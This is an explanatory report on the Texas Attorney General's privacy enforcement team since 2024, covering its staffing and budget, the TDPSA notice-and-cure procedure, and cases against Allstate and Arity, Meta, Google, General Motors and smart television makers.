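# The Texas Attorney General's data privacy and security team: its staff, powers and cases since 2024

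## How the team was created, staffed and led

The Texas Attorney General's data privacy and security team is a group of state lawyers, analysts and technical staff who investigate how companies handle personal data and sue some of them. Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, announced the team on 4 June 2024, four weeks before the state's new general privacy law took effect. His office has called it both the Data Privacy and Security Team and the Privacy and Tech Team. Paxton leaves in January 2027 after three terms, and a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, will take over the team and its cases.

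Texas voters elect the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, every four years, separately from the governor. The Office of the Attorney General represents the state in court, defends state laws against legal challenges and runs the child support system. It also enforces consumer law, mainly through civil suits in which the state asks a judge to order a company to stop a practice and pay penalties. The office's Consumer Protection Division, which long predates the privacy team, handles this work. The office describes consumer protection on its website as "accepting complaints, filing civil cases in the public interest and educating Texans" about scams. The division has traditionally relied on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices-Consumer Protection Act of 1973 (DTPA), the general law against misleading consumers.

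### The launch

The Katy News, in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Data Privacy and Security Initiative*, reprinted the office's press release. Paxton promised "aggressive enforcement of Texas privacy laws" by a new team inside the Consumer Protection Division, and the release listed the laws it would enforce:

- the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), the new general privacy law, in force since 1 July 2024
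- the Texas Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (the biometric law), under which a company needs consent before it captures identifiers such as fingerprints or face geometry for a commercial purpose
- the data broker law, under which companies that trade in data about people they did not collect it from must register with the Secretary of State
- the Identity Theft Enforcement and Protection Act, which covers data breaches
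- the DTPA
- two federal laws: COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which protects the data of children under 13, and HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which protects medical records

The body of the release mentions artificial intelligence once, in a quotation from Paxton, who said that companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" present risks that the office takes very seriously. None of the laws on the list is about AI. Texas did not pass an AI law until 2025, when the legislature adopted the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). In 2024, the team could therefore act against an AI company only on the same grounds as any other company, such as misleading its customers or mishandling their data.

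Warminsky's *Privacy abuses will meet 'full force of the law'* also reported at the time that the new team was within the existing consumer protection unit. The Texas Tribune noted that Paxton had sued Meta and Google over biometric data in 2022, two years before the team was announced.

### How big the team is

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office first said in a release that the team was "poised to become among the largest in the country" enforcing privacy laws. Thirteen months later, on 21 July 2025, the office said in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Leads Nation in Protecting Americans' Data Privacy* that Paxton had established "one of the largest and most aggressive" privacy and technology enforcement initiatives in the country. Neither release includes a headcount, so checking the claim requires figures from other sources.

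The earliest numbers come from the Legislative Budget Board, which advises Texas lawmakers on money. It asks state agencies what a bill would cost them and publishes the answer as a fiscal note. Its *Fiscal Note, 88th Legislative Regular Session* (2023) covers the bill that became the TDPSA. The attorney general's office told the board it would need twelve new posts: five lawyers, three analysts, two legal assistants, a programmer and a system administrator. The board put the total cost at $7.5 million over two years. About 60 percent of that was for technology, chiefly a one-time $3.6 million to build a computer system, and about $3 million was for the twelve employees.

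Two years later, the office asked for the same number of additional posts. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), which covers House Bill 149 (later TRAIGA), lists quite a different mix of costs.

| Estimate for the attorney general's office | TDPSA bill, May 2023 | AI bill, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New posts | 12 | 12 |
| Lawyers among them | 5 | 4 |
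| Staff cost per year | about $1.5 million, benefits included | about $1.3 million, salaries only |
| Outside experts | part of a $0.25 million yearly technology charge | $4 million per year |
| One-time technology cost | $3.6 million | $4.1 million |

The office expected to spend three times as much on consultants and expert witnesses, such as machine learning engineers, as on the salaries of its own new staff. A privacy case can often rest on a company's notices and contracts, but the office evidently thought that to prove what an AI system does, it would have to hire people who could analyze the system and explain it to a judge.

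These are estimates of need, and both bills, in the board's standard wording, "would make no appropriation", so lawmakers had to fund the posts separately in the state budget. According to the 2025 note, no agency would have to carry out the AI bill without a specific appropriation. The team cannot fund itself from penalties under the TDPSA either, because they go to the state's general fund. The law firm Kramer Levin wrote in *Texas positions itself as a privacy enforcement leader* that the 2024 initiative began "with new funding and resources", but gave no amount.

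Two outside counts give a better idea of who actually turned up for work. George and Newman (2025), in *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy*, described the team in March 2025 as "more than ten lawyers strong" and likely to grow. George and Newman are partners at the law firm Haynes Boone, and lawyers who advise companies on privacy have some reason to make the regulator sound formidable. But their figure fits with one from the advertising trade press. In AdExchanger's *Texas Is Getting Tough On Data Protection*, also from 2025, the count is roughly 20 people working specifically on privacy, including lawyers, analysts, technologists and support staff. (The article wrongly dates the whole Consumer Protection Division to June 2024. Its headcount, though, is for privacy staff alone.)

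By its first anniversary, the team had at least twice as many lawyers as the office had requested in 2023. New hires may explain the difference, or the office may have moved in lawyers who were already doing this work elsewhere in the division. Neither count separates the two groups.

AdExchanger's comparison of states supports the description of Texas's 20-person team as "among the largest". California had just over 40 people, and most other states had far fewer than 10. Oregon, for example, had two assistant attorneys general, a policy analyst and a research analyst, and was trying to recruit a third lawyer. The real gap between Texas and California is probably wider, because California has a separate privacy agency and its attorney general also brings privacy cases.

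Texas had fewer privacy officials per person than California or Oregon. It had about two for every three million residents, while California and Oregon each had roughly one per million. Texas has about 31 million residents, California about 39 million and Oregon a little over 4 million. The office's claim is fair as a statement about total headcount, which does matter when the opponent is a company with a large legal budget.

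### What was new in 2024

The Texas Attorney General's office already had "a dedicated team focused on privacy and technology" in 2007, according to Singer (2025) in *AG Watch*. That December, the office filed two suits under COPPA, against Future US, which ran a website about video games, and The Doll Palace, an interactive site. The state alleged that both had collected personal information from children under 13 without adequate parental consent. Singer calls Texas the first state to sue under that law, while George and Newman call it one of the first.

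Singer knows the office's history first-hand, since he worked there for more than two decades and ran the Consumer Protection Division. He is also partly defending his own record, because he represented the state in the Doll Palace case, but other parts of the history support his account. George and Newman trace the office's privacy work back to suits over junk faxes around 2000. They also mention its leading role in multistate investigations, including one into a data breach at Home Depot that ended in a $17.5 million settlement in 2020. According to Singer, lawyers from the 2007 team later led the office's biggest data security matters, including the 2024 settlement with the hotel company Marriott over a breach that had lasted four years.

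Some of the new team's early successes began before the team existed. Singer lists the Meta settlement of July 2024 among the actions that backed up the launch, but the office had filed that suit in February 2022. He also lists an investigation of car manufacturers, but Warminsky had already mentioned a preliminary version of it when reporting the launch.

The first difference is that the 2007 team had no general privacy statute to work with, whereas the 2024 team started with one that only the attorney general can enforce. George and Newman acknowledge that Texas had not been idle before then, but they emphasize this wider choice of laws. They expected the office to keep using the new laws alongside the DTPA.

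Singer also noticed that the office now targeted Fortune 100 companies, announced investigations publicly when it might once have told a company privately, and went to court after shorter inquiries. Singer used to make such decisions and now advises companies affected by them, and this account is probably the best evidence that more than the name changed in 2024. It doesn't show whether the team was larger than its predecessor, because Singer does not say how many people worked on privacy in 2007.

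Tyler Bridegan, the office's director of privacy and tech enforcement, explained the new approach to companies in gentler terms than the press releases used. At an April 2025 webinar reported by AdExchanger, he advised companies to "engage early and engage often", even in the smallest investigations. He described a "lens of reasonableness" under which a company could expect Texas to accept a practice it had adopted to comply with California's law, and the team would not quarrel over word choice in a privacy notice. A team of 20 that polices a state the size of Texas has good reason to want most companies to fix problems without a legal fight. The harsher press releases are compatible with that aim, because publicity about lawsuits prompts other companies to contact the office.

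Bridegan left within six months, more than a year before the office itself changed leaders. Bloomberg Law's *Texas AG Privacy Lawyer Joins Womble Bond Dickinson in Houston* (6 October 2025) reported that he had joined the firm as a partner in privacy and cybersecurity, and named no successor at the office.

### A new attorney general

Singer predicted in March 2025 that the aggressive push would last "at least as long as Paxton's tenure", which is now nearly over. Paxton ran for the US Senate in November 2026 and lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Nathan Johnson, a state senator from Dallas and a corporate litigator, will replace Paxton as attorney general after beating the Republican state senator Mayes Middleton by more than five percentage points. Johnson is the first Democrat to win the post since 1994 (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG*).

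Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson wants to focus on consumer protection and rebuild the office, Asch (2026) reported within a week of the election in *Texas' new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection*. Johnson gave more detail in a Texas Tribune interview on 1 December, which local papers picked up. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026), his most urgent priorities include consumer protection, antitrust enforcement and market competition, all of which he says Paxton neglected in favor of partisan crusades.

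That is hard to reconcile with the office's own account, in which Texas is "the watchdog for the nation's privacy rights" and the privacy team investigated more than 200 companies in a single year. Both men have an interest in their version, but they may also be talking about different things. Consumer protection also covers much besides personal data, from home repair fraud to fake charities, and a new privacy team of 20 doesn't show how the rest of the division fared. If the office staffed the team partly by moving lawyers from that other work, some of the growth in privacy left fewer people to do it. The staffing record does count against any suggestion that Paxton neglected privacy in particular.

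Johnson's statements about technology companies have so far focused on competition and corruption. The Tribune listed Big Tech among the subjects of its interview, Klibanoff's *Q&A* (2026). In November, Ehsan's *Texas' Next Attorney General Vows "Tremendous Scrutiny" of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* (2026) reported that Johnson had promised to scrutinize any deal between Elon Musk's two largest companies. A 1983 state law might give Johnson the means to do so. During the campaign, Johnson wrote that giving Musk "preferential access to state contracts" because of wealth and connections would be corruption, according to Talking Points Memo's *New Dem Texas AG Campaigned on Investigating Elon Musk* (2026). Neither remark is about personal data, but both suggest that Johnson is willing to take on large technology firms.

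Paxton's office dropped almost two dozen suits between the election and 1 December. *Texas drops abortion pill suits against out-of-state providers* (Runnels, 2026) covers one group of them. *Paxton drops anti-trans lawsuits against doctors* (Tammye, 2026) covers another, along with suits against the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the Latino voting group Jolt, the immigrant group FIEL and Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that helps migrants. The office also moved to end its case against the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue (*Failed MAGA Senate candidate cuts last lifeline on splashy lawsuit*, Raw Story, 2026). None of these is a privacy case, and they account for only part of the total. All were politically charged, and Johnson was likely to abandon them. "These cases are being dropped right now so that I don't drop them," Johnson told the Tribune.

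Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026) report in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* that Johnson intends to review all of his predecessor's lawsuits. He has not exempted the privacy suits, though he has little reason to drop them, having campaigned on consumer protection. The political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus told Rahman (2026), in *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda*, that a Texas attorney general has "enormous discretion over which cases to pursue". That discretion is close to absolute under the TDPSA, the biometric law and TRAIGA, because private citizens cannot sue under any of the three.

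## How a privacy case moves from complaint to lawsuit

A Texan who thinks a company has broken the TDPSA cannot sue under that law, but can complain to the company and then to the attorney general. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act* (2023) gives residents the right to see, correct, delete and copy the data a company holds about them. They can also refuse to let the company sell it or use it for targeted advertising. The company has 45 days to respond to a request and can extend this once by another 45. If the company refuses the request, the person can appeal to it. If the appeal fails, the company must direct the person to the attorney general's online complaint form.

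The Texas Attorney General's office opened a privacy complaint portal in July 2024 and received more than 2,000 complaints in the first year.

### From complaint to formal demand

Complaints are only one source of cases. AdExchanger's *Inside The Mind Of A Former Privacy Regulator*, an interview with Tyler Bridegan after he left the team, also mentions headlines and the regulators' own experience as consumers. Bridegan said Connecticut and Oregon follow up on every complaint, but Texas gets too many to do that and focuses on "bigger cases where it makes sense to litigate". He also discussed the politics, saying that privacy enforcement is popular with voters of both parties and that many attorneys general were about to face an election. One person's complaint about a slow reply to a deletion request is therefore unlikely to become a case unless it fits a larger pattern.

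The first contact is often informal. A state lawyer asks the company what it does with certain data, and the company explains or changes the practice. According to Bridegan, most such contacts end without a formal investigation or a public settlement, as long as the company responds openly and fixes what it can. Regulators dig deeper when a company seems evasive. Bridegan now advises companies, so he has a reason to recommend early cooperation and early legal advice, but the office's numbers fit his account. In a July 2025 release, the office reported that the team had investigated more than 200 companies in a year and sent "dozens" of violation notices under the TDPSA. The release mentions only three new lawsuits, against Allstate, General Motors and TikTok. It does not break down the other investigations, some of which may still have been open.

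If informal contact fails or the office skips it, the next step is a civil investigative demand. The office can issue this formal order for documents or answers before it sues. To issue one under the TDPSA, the office needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has violated or is violating the law. The procedure comes from Texas's antitrust statute, which also lets a company ask a court to narrow a demand or set it aside.

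The office can use a demand to obtain the company's data protection assessment. A company must write one if it sells personal data, uses it for targeted advertising, processes sensitive data, or profiles people in a way that carries a foreseeable risk of harm. The assessment has to weigh the benefits of the practice against the risks to consumers, considering any safeguards and what consumers would reasonably expect. It stays confidential, and handing it over does not waive attorney-client privilege. The demand may still reveal that the company broke the law by failing to write a required assessment, or that managers knew about a risk and went ahead.

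### Notice and cure

Before it can sue under the TDPSA, the office must send the company a written notice naming the specific provisions it believes the company has violated. The company then has 30 days. The office cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation and also provides a written statement that it:

- cured the violation
- told the affected consumer, if it has that person's contact details
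- supplied documents showing how it fixed the problem
- changed its internal policies, where necessary, to prevent a repeat

The current text from the Texas Legislature sets a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation for a company that breaks the promises in its statement or violates the law "following the cure period". Read literally, that phrase doesn't cover anything the company did before the 30 days ran out, even if it never fixed the problem. The office would presumably dispute that reading.

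If the company does not cure the violation, the office can ask a court for penalties, an injunction (an order to stop the practice) and reimbursement of its legal and investigative costs. The two sides can settle before or after the office sues.

### Four laws compared

Of the four state laws that the office uses most readily against companies that trade in data, only the TDPSA gives companies a right to cure, so the office's choice of law can matter as much as the facts.

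The TDPSA has the broadest reach. It applies regardless of a company's revenue or number of customers, though it exempts banks, nonprofits, universities, electric utilities and health care businesses covered by HIPAA. Small businesses are mostly exempt too, but they still need consent to sell sensitive data. Other companies need consent to process it in any way. Sensitive data includes health diagnoses, religion, ethnicity, sexuality, immigration status, data from a known child under 13, and any location accurate to within 1,750 feet. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does a click obtained through manipulative design. A company that sells sensitive data must post the sentence "NOTICE: We may sell your sensitive personal data."

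The DTPA is useful when a company has misled people about its practices, but less useful when the company described them truthfully and never got consent. According to Justia's *2025 Texas Statutes* (2025), the Consumer Protection Division must contact a business at least seven days before suing, unless it has reason to believe that the business will avoid being served or destroy records, or that delay will cause immediate harm. Unlike a cure under the TDPSA, stopping the conduct after being contacted does not end the case. A court can also order compensation for consumers, which the TDPSA does not mention. The office sued General Motors under the DTPA in August 2024.

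The biometric law covers fingerprints, voiceprints, face and hand geometry, and scans of the retina or iris. A company that has consent to capture them must still protect them with reasonable care. It must also destroy them within a year after the purpose of collecting them has expired, with some exceptions, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. The maximum penalty in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, $25,000 per violation, is the highest of the four. TRAIGA, the 2025 law on AI, narrowed the biometric law somewhat. For instance, training an AI system on images of faces does not necessarily fall under the biometric law if nobody uses the data to identify particular people, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

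The data broker law is mainly a registration scheme. Its chapter of the *Business and Commerce Code* covers companies that earn more than half their revenue from data they did not collect directly from the people concerned, or any revenue from such data on more than 50,000 people. They pay $300 a year and declare what kinds of data they trade, whether they vet buyers and how many security breaches they had in the previous year. Until September 2025, the law defined a broker as a business whose "principal source of revenue" was this trade. The Texas Attorney General's *Texas Data Broker Act* still uses that definition, but the legislature has dropped the condition, so a large company that earns only a small share of its revenue from data may now have to register.

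| Law | Main prohibitions | Maximum penalty | Right to cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPSA | Processing sensitive data without consent; collecting more than necessary; ignoring opt-outs | $7,500 per violation | Yes, 30 days after written notice |
| DTPA | False, misleading or deceptive business practices | $10,000 per violation, plus up to $250,000 if the practice targeted the money or property of people 65 or older | No, but usually seven days' warning |
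| Biometric law | Capturing biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose without consent; keeping them too long | $25,000 per violation | No |
| Data broker law | Trading without registration or without a notice on the broker's website | $10,000 in any 12 months | No |

Penalties for brokers start at $100 a day plus unpaid fees. In June 2024 the office wrote to more than 100 companies that had apparently failed to register, and by July 2025 the register held over 200 names. The letters probably prompted some of those registrations, though some brokers may have heard about the law in other ways.

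The penalties differ widely. Suppose a company keeps selling the locations of 100,000 Texans without consent after its cure period ends. If a court counts one violation per person and imposes the maximum, the company owes $750 million. An unregistered broker that owes one year's fee reaches the $10,000 cap on the 97th day and pays nothing more for the rest of those 12 months, however many people are in its database.

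The larger figure depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $7,500 if the court treated the whole practice as a single violation, but could far exceed $750 million if it counted every sale. The TDPSA does not say how to count violations, and no Texas court appears to have settled the question. The TDPSA also lacks the DTPA's list of factors for choosing an amount below the maximum, which includes the seriousness of the conduct, the company's history and the sum needed to deter others.

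Brokers can also face penalties beyond their low cap. A broker with poor data security commits a deceptive trade practice, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and one that sells sensitive data without consent can also be liable under the TDPSA. Registration may help the office mainly by giving it a list of companies to look into.

### Does the right to cure weaken the law?

Some states guaranteed companies a chance to cure, or fix, violations only while their privacy laws were new. In Connecticut and Colorado, that guarantee lapsed around the end of 2024. The Texas right has no end date, and one objection is that it lets companies commit a first offence without penalty. A company that doubts anyone will notice can sell location data without consent until a letter arrives, then stop within 30 days and keep the proceeds. It also can't retrieve records that buyers already have. The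 TDPSA does not define "cure", so it is unclear whether a promise to stop selling would be enough.

For many other violations, a cure is a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. If a privacy notice lacks a required sentence or an opt-out link doesn't work, consumers gain more from a repair this month than from a judgment in three years. Letters also take a small team far less time than lawsuits. Some of the law's standards, such as the rule that companies may collect only what is "reasonably necessary", are also loose enough that a company can break them in good faith.

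The objection is convincing for secret sales of sensitive data but fairly weak for defective paperwork. A right to cure that excluded those secret sales would answer most of it. In the meantime, the DTPA covers some of these cases, because a company that sells data secretly has often misled its customers as well. It is hard to tell how much deterrence Texas loses in practice. The office has reported "dozens" of notices, but that figure does not show how many companies cured their violations or how many later resumed them.

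### Texas v. Allstate and Arity

The first lawsuit under the TDPSA arose from the sale of driving data. In June 2024 the office opened an inquiry into several carmakers after press reports that they were collecting data from customers' cars and selling it. The TDPSA was not yet in force, so the office had to rely on older law, chiefly the DTPA. Insurers could also get phone data on driving from suppliers such as Arity, an analytics business founded by the insurer Allstate.

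The office sent Arity a warning letter, and it had to give written notice of its TDPSA claims by 14 December 2024. On 13 January 2025 it sued Allstate and several related companies in Montgomery County, north of Houston. The office calls this the first suit in the nation under a comprehensive state privacy law, but California filed a complaint against the retailer Sephora under its own such law in August 2022, together with a $1.2 million settlement.

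The case concerns a software development kit, a package of ready-made code that developers build into their own apps. According to the state's petition, Arity paid developers to include its kit in apps such as Life360, which families use to see each other's location, and GasBuddy, which compares fuel prices. When a user let the app see the phone's location for the app's own purposes, the kit also collected readings from the phone's location and motion sensors and sent them to Arity, which worked out when the person was driving, how fast, and how hard they braked.

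Arity allegedly used personal details from the apps to match these records to individuals. Allstate could use the results to set premiums, and Arity sold them to other insurers. The state said 45 million people across the US were tracked, as MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary* (2025) reported. The state also alleged that the method could mistake a passenger for the driver, so someone riding in a speeding taxi might be recorded as speeding.

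The petition makes claims under three laws. Under the TDPSA, the state alleges that the companies processed precise location data without consent and failed to give consumers a proper privacy notice or tell them about the sale of their data. Under the data broker law, it alleges that Arity failed to register as required. Under the Texas Insurance Code, it alleges that the companies engaged in unfair and deceptive practices in the insurance business. The Insurance Code claim does not depend on the TDPSA's cure procedure.

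Allstate replied that Arity collects data only after consumers consent in a simple and transparent way, and that it complies with the law. The central question is therefore what people agreed to when they gave an app access to their location. The statute's strict definition of consent favors the state, since agreeing to broad terms of use is not enough. Much would still depend on what each app showed its users. Allstate would benefit a good deal from a clear, separate screen about driving data, but not from a line deep in a privacy policy.

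The courts have not got that far, because the companies first disputed whether Texas could sue them in its own courts. A company can be sued on any subject in a state where it is "at home", normally where it has its headquarters or is incorporated. Elsewhere, the claim must arise from the company's own dealings with that state. On 10 April 2025 Judge Vince Santini accepted the companies' objection in a one-page order covering Allstate Corp. and its subsidiary Arity 875 LLC. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) described the order as one in a series of setbacks for the office. An appeals panel had also overruled the trial judge in a suit against Google and found that Texas courts lacked jurisdiction, The Texas Lawbook reported.

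The order was narrower than that headline suggests. *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (2025), a December 2025 filing by the Texas Attorney General, lists Arity 875 as the only company opposing the state in the appeal. It still lists five other companies as defendants: three Allstate insurers and two other Arity businesses.

The appeal went to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, which hears cases involving the state. That court had already given the office some encouragement in October 2025, when it allowed a DTPA suit against the review site Yelp, another out-of-state company, to proceed. It found Yelp's dealings with Texas sufficient for jurisdiction over that particular claim, as the Texas Civil Justice League's *15th court of appeals texas has specific jurisdiction over yelp* explains. The court refused to consider the state's other argument, that Yelp had accepted Texas jurisdiction by registering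 to do business there, because the state raised it too late. Arity can argue that its case differs from Yelp's because its software reached Texans through apps that other companies ran. But its product was information about where people drove, which for Texans was largely on Texas roads.

At the hearing on 21 May 2026, the justices pressed the lawyers on Arity's ties to Texas users' data (Martínez, *Texas Panel Weighs If AG Can Sue Allstate Data Unit In State*, 2026). The justices seemed divided. Chief Justice Scott Brister was openly skeptical of the argument that Paxton should have sued in Illinois, where Arity is based (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court*, 2026).

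No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Voters had by then removed all three of the court's Republican justices, and within days of the vote the court canceled oral arguments in a dispute over hemp rules (Leggio, 2026, *Texas Appeals Court Cancels Oral Arguments in Challenge to Hemp Rules*). If the justices do not decide the Arity appeal before they leave, their successors may have to, with Nathan Johnson's office representing the state. A win for Arity would make the TDPSA harder to use against data companies based outside Texas that reach Texans through other firms' apps. Texas might then have to sue such a company in its home state and persuade a judge there to apply Texas law.

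## Cases about the collection and sale of personal data

Meta and Google have agreed to pay Texas a combined $2.775 billion over personal data. Both settlements ended suits that the office filed in 2022 under laws older than the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), including the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA). Its later suits against General Motors, five television makers and WhatsApp also rely on the DTPA.

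### Meta and facial recognition

In 2011 Facebook, now Meta, introduced Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the people in users' photos. Its software measured the geometry of each face and compared it with stored records. Facebook turned the feature on by default. According to the Texas Attorney General's release on the settlement, the company ran the software for more than a decade on virtually every face in uploaded photos, and most Texans did not know.

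Texas sued Meta in February 2022 in Harrison County, in East Texas, under the DTPA and the state's 2009 biometric law. The suit was the first brought under that law. Meta called it meritless. In November 2021 the company had announced that it would shut the system down and delete the facial records of more than a billion people, but Texas disputed whether Meta had done enough, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

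Meta settled for $1.4 billion without admitting wrongdoing, and the two sides published the terms on 30 July 2024. The office said the deal would "stop the company's practice", but Meta had announced months before the suit that it was ending the practice. The settlement did add a procedure for future uses of biometric data, described in *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor* (Swift, 2024). Meta can tell the state about a planned use, and the state has 30 days to respond. If the state does not object, it cannot later sue Meta over that use under the biometric law or the TDPSA, unless circumstances change materially or Meta's disclosure was materially false or misleading.

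Hendrix (2024) notes in *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion* that the state must send Meta written notice and allow 60 days of talks before suing, even when Meta has disclosed nothing. The biometric law gives no other company such a warning period, and Meta's is twice as long as the TDPSA's. The procedure also covers AI. Once the state has cleared a model, it can't later argue that training the model on people's images or voices made its use unlawful. In return, the state gets an early look at Meta's plans if Meta chooses to disclose them.

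### Google and location data

On 24 January 2022, a few weeks before the Meta suit, the state sued Google under the DTPA. It alleged that Google kept tracking people who had turned off the Location History setting, after telling them that "the places you go are no longer stored". In May, according to the marketing publication PPC Land, the state added a claim that the Incognito browsing mode gave users a false sense of privacy. The law firm Bracewell (2025) describes a second suit from 2022, over biometric identifiers, in which the state accused Google of storing voiceprints and face geometry without informing users.

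Google settled after winning two appeals court rulings. In January 2025, a state appeals court held that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over the location suit. Days later, another appeals court allowed Google to question the state under oath about its allegations in both cases, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025). The office appealed both rulings to the Texas Supreme Court. According to Casady's *Texas Reaches $1.375B Settlement with Google in Data Privacy Suits* (2025), it told the justices that defendants in two other cases, including Allstate, were already citing the jurisdiction ruling. The two sides announced a $1.375 billion settlement on 9 May 2025, and Google signed the final agreement on 31 October.

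Google was winning when it agreed to the large settlement, but it still faced legal risks. The jurisdiction ruling covered only one of the suits, and the Supreme Court could have reversed it. The biometric law also allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so 55,000 violations could have cost Google as much as the entire settlement. Google's spokesman said the deal settled "a raft of old claims" about product policies that the company had "long since changed".

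The Texas Tribune reported in *Ken Paxton says Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion* (2025) that Google said it had admitted nothing and did not have to change any product. Bloomberg Law found one requirement, that Google update some wording in its privacy disclosures, but Google said it had already made or announced those changes.

Forty other states had settled with Google over location tracking in 2022 for $391.5 million. Texas stayed out of that deal and got about three and a half times as much, though its settlement also covered the biometric and Incognito claims. The forty-state settlement put more requirements on Google's conduct than Texas's did. It required Google to give users new disclosures, limit the location data it shared with advertisers and report every year on its compliance.

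### How much credit the privacy team deserves

In July 2025 the Texas Attorney General listed both settlements among the results of the past year's privacy drive. The Meta settlement almost certainly did not result from that drive. The two sides reached an agreement in principle in May 2024, just over a week before the trial was due to start, according to *Texas Obtains $1.4B Settlement From Meta over Facial Recognition Data* (Torralva, 2024). Paxton did not announce the team until 4 June. The new team could at most have helped to finish the paperwork, though some of its members may have worked on the case earlier in other roles. The Texas Lawbook named six of the office's own lawyers in the case, alongside six from private firms.

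The team has a better claim to some credit for the Google settlement, which came eleven months after the team's launch. But the office filed both suits in 2022, well before the team existed, and private lawyers dominated at least one of them. Casady lists ten lawyers for the state in the location case, and only one, Jacob Beach, worked for the office. Others may have contributed without appearing in court. JD Journal's *Google to cover $190 million in legal fees in Texas privacy-settlement deal*, a secondhand account of court filings, puts the office's share for its own legal costs at about $71 million. If that is right, public employees may have done a lot of the work, but the figure doesn't show which team they belonged to.

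### What the private firms earned

The office hired Keller Postman and McKool Smith for the Meta case and relied mainly on Norton Rose Fulbright for the Google cases. The firms worked on contingency, so they would have earned nothing if the state had lost. If the state won, a firm could charge a percentage of the recovery or four times its normal hourly bill, whichever was less. Norton Rose partners, whose normal rate was $945 an hour, therefore billed $3,780 an hour.

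Keller Postman's percentage would have come to $154 million, but the hourly formula produced a lower figure. The firm billed $97 million, including expenses, for about 28,000 hours of work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). McKool Smith's bill brought the total for the Meta case to $143 million. Norton Rose billed $156.5 million for the Google cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026). The three firms billed a total of almost $300 million, nearly 11 percent of the two settlements. The twelve employees the office requested in 2023 to enforce the TDPSA would have cost about $1.5 million a year, so the amount billed would have covered their cost for roughly 200 years.

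Paxton told lawmakers that large companies have "practically unlimited resources that would swamp most legal teams". The hours worked on the Meta case support his argument. McKool Smith worked about half as many hours as Keller Postman, and together the two firms worked roughly 42,000, which is more than two years of full-time work for ten lawyers. That case alone could have occupied every lawyer on the new privacy team.

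Critics object to how the office chose the firms and what it paid them. The Texas Tribune found in *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office's work* (2025) that the office awarded the contracts without competitive bids. Zina Bash, Keller Postman's co-lead lawyer on the Meta case, was a senior adviser to Paxton until early 2021. The office has approved 13 contingency contracts since 2015, while the attorneys general of California and New York have approved none. Darren McCarty once ran the office's civil litigation and was among the senior staff who reported Paxton to the FBI in 2020. He said contingency contracts give private lawyers a reason to focus on money rather than on terms that protect residents. The Meta and Google settlements fit his criticism, although a government lawyer might also have struggled to win new limits on practices that the companies had mostly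 abandoned.

The state's share of the money from Meta goes to its general revenue fund. According to Swift's breakdown of the payments, which run until 2028, the state gets about $1.16 billion and lawyers get up to $237 million. Those shares make up the full amount, so the people whose faces Facebook scanned get nothing directly. In Illinois, Facebook users received most of a $650 million class action settlement over facial recognition.

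### General Motors

The Texas Attorney General sued General Motors in August 2024, in the first of these suits after the team's launch. The case grew out of the office's inquiry into carmakers. It accused GM of unlawfully collecting the driving data of more than 1.5 million Texans and selling it to insurers without the drivers' knowledge or consent. According to CBT News in *Texas AG sues GM for allegedly selling driver data without consent*, the state alleges that equipment in vehicles from 2015 and later recorded and transmitted detailed data every time someone drove. Insurers could get such data through two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions.

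Texas was the first state to sue GM over its sale of driving data, but California settled first. The Texas case was still pending in May 2026, according to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*. Under the California settlement, GM pays $12.75 million and may not sell driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, as Engadget reported in *GM agrees to pay $12.75 million to settle California lawsuit*. Many of GM's new obligations resemble those in its earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, so Texas may have little left to win except money. A payment of $10 for each affected Texan would come to $15 million, more than California's settlement.

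### Smart televisions

In December 2025 the office sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL over automated content recognition, a technology that identifies what is on a television screen. The television samples the picture and reduces each sample to a short digital code, or fingerprint. A computer compares the fingerprints with those of known programs, films, advertisements and games. A match shows what the household is watching, and advertisers can use the viewing history to target ads to the household. Because the system works from the picture itself, it can identify programs from both cable and streaming services, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026).

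The office alleged that the televisions captured an image every 500 milliseconds, or 7,200 images an hour. On 5 January 2026 a court temporarily barred Samsung from collecting Texans' viewing data, finding that it had probably violated the DTPA. The court withdrew the order the next day, according to the technology site CyberInsider. The same day, the office called the order "a major victory" in a press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Major Win by Stopping Samsung* (2026).

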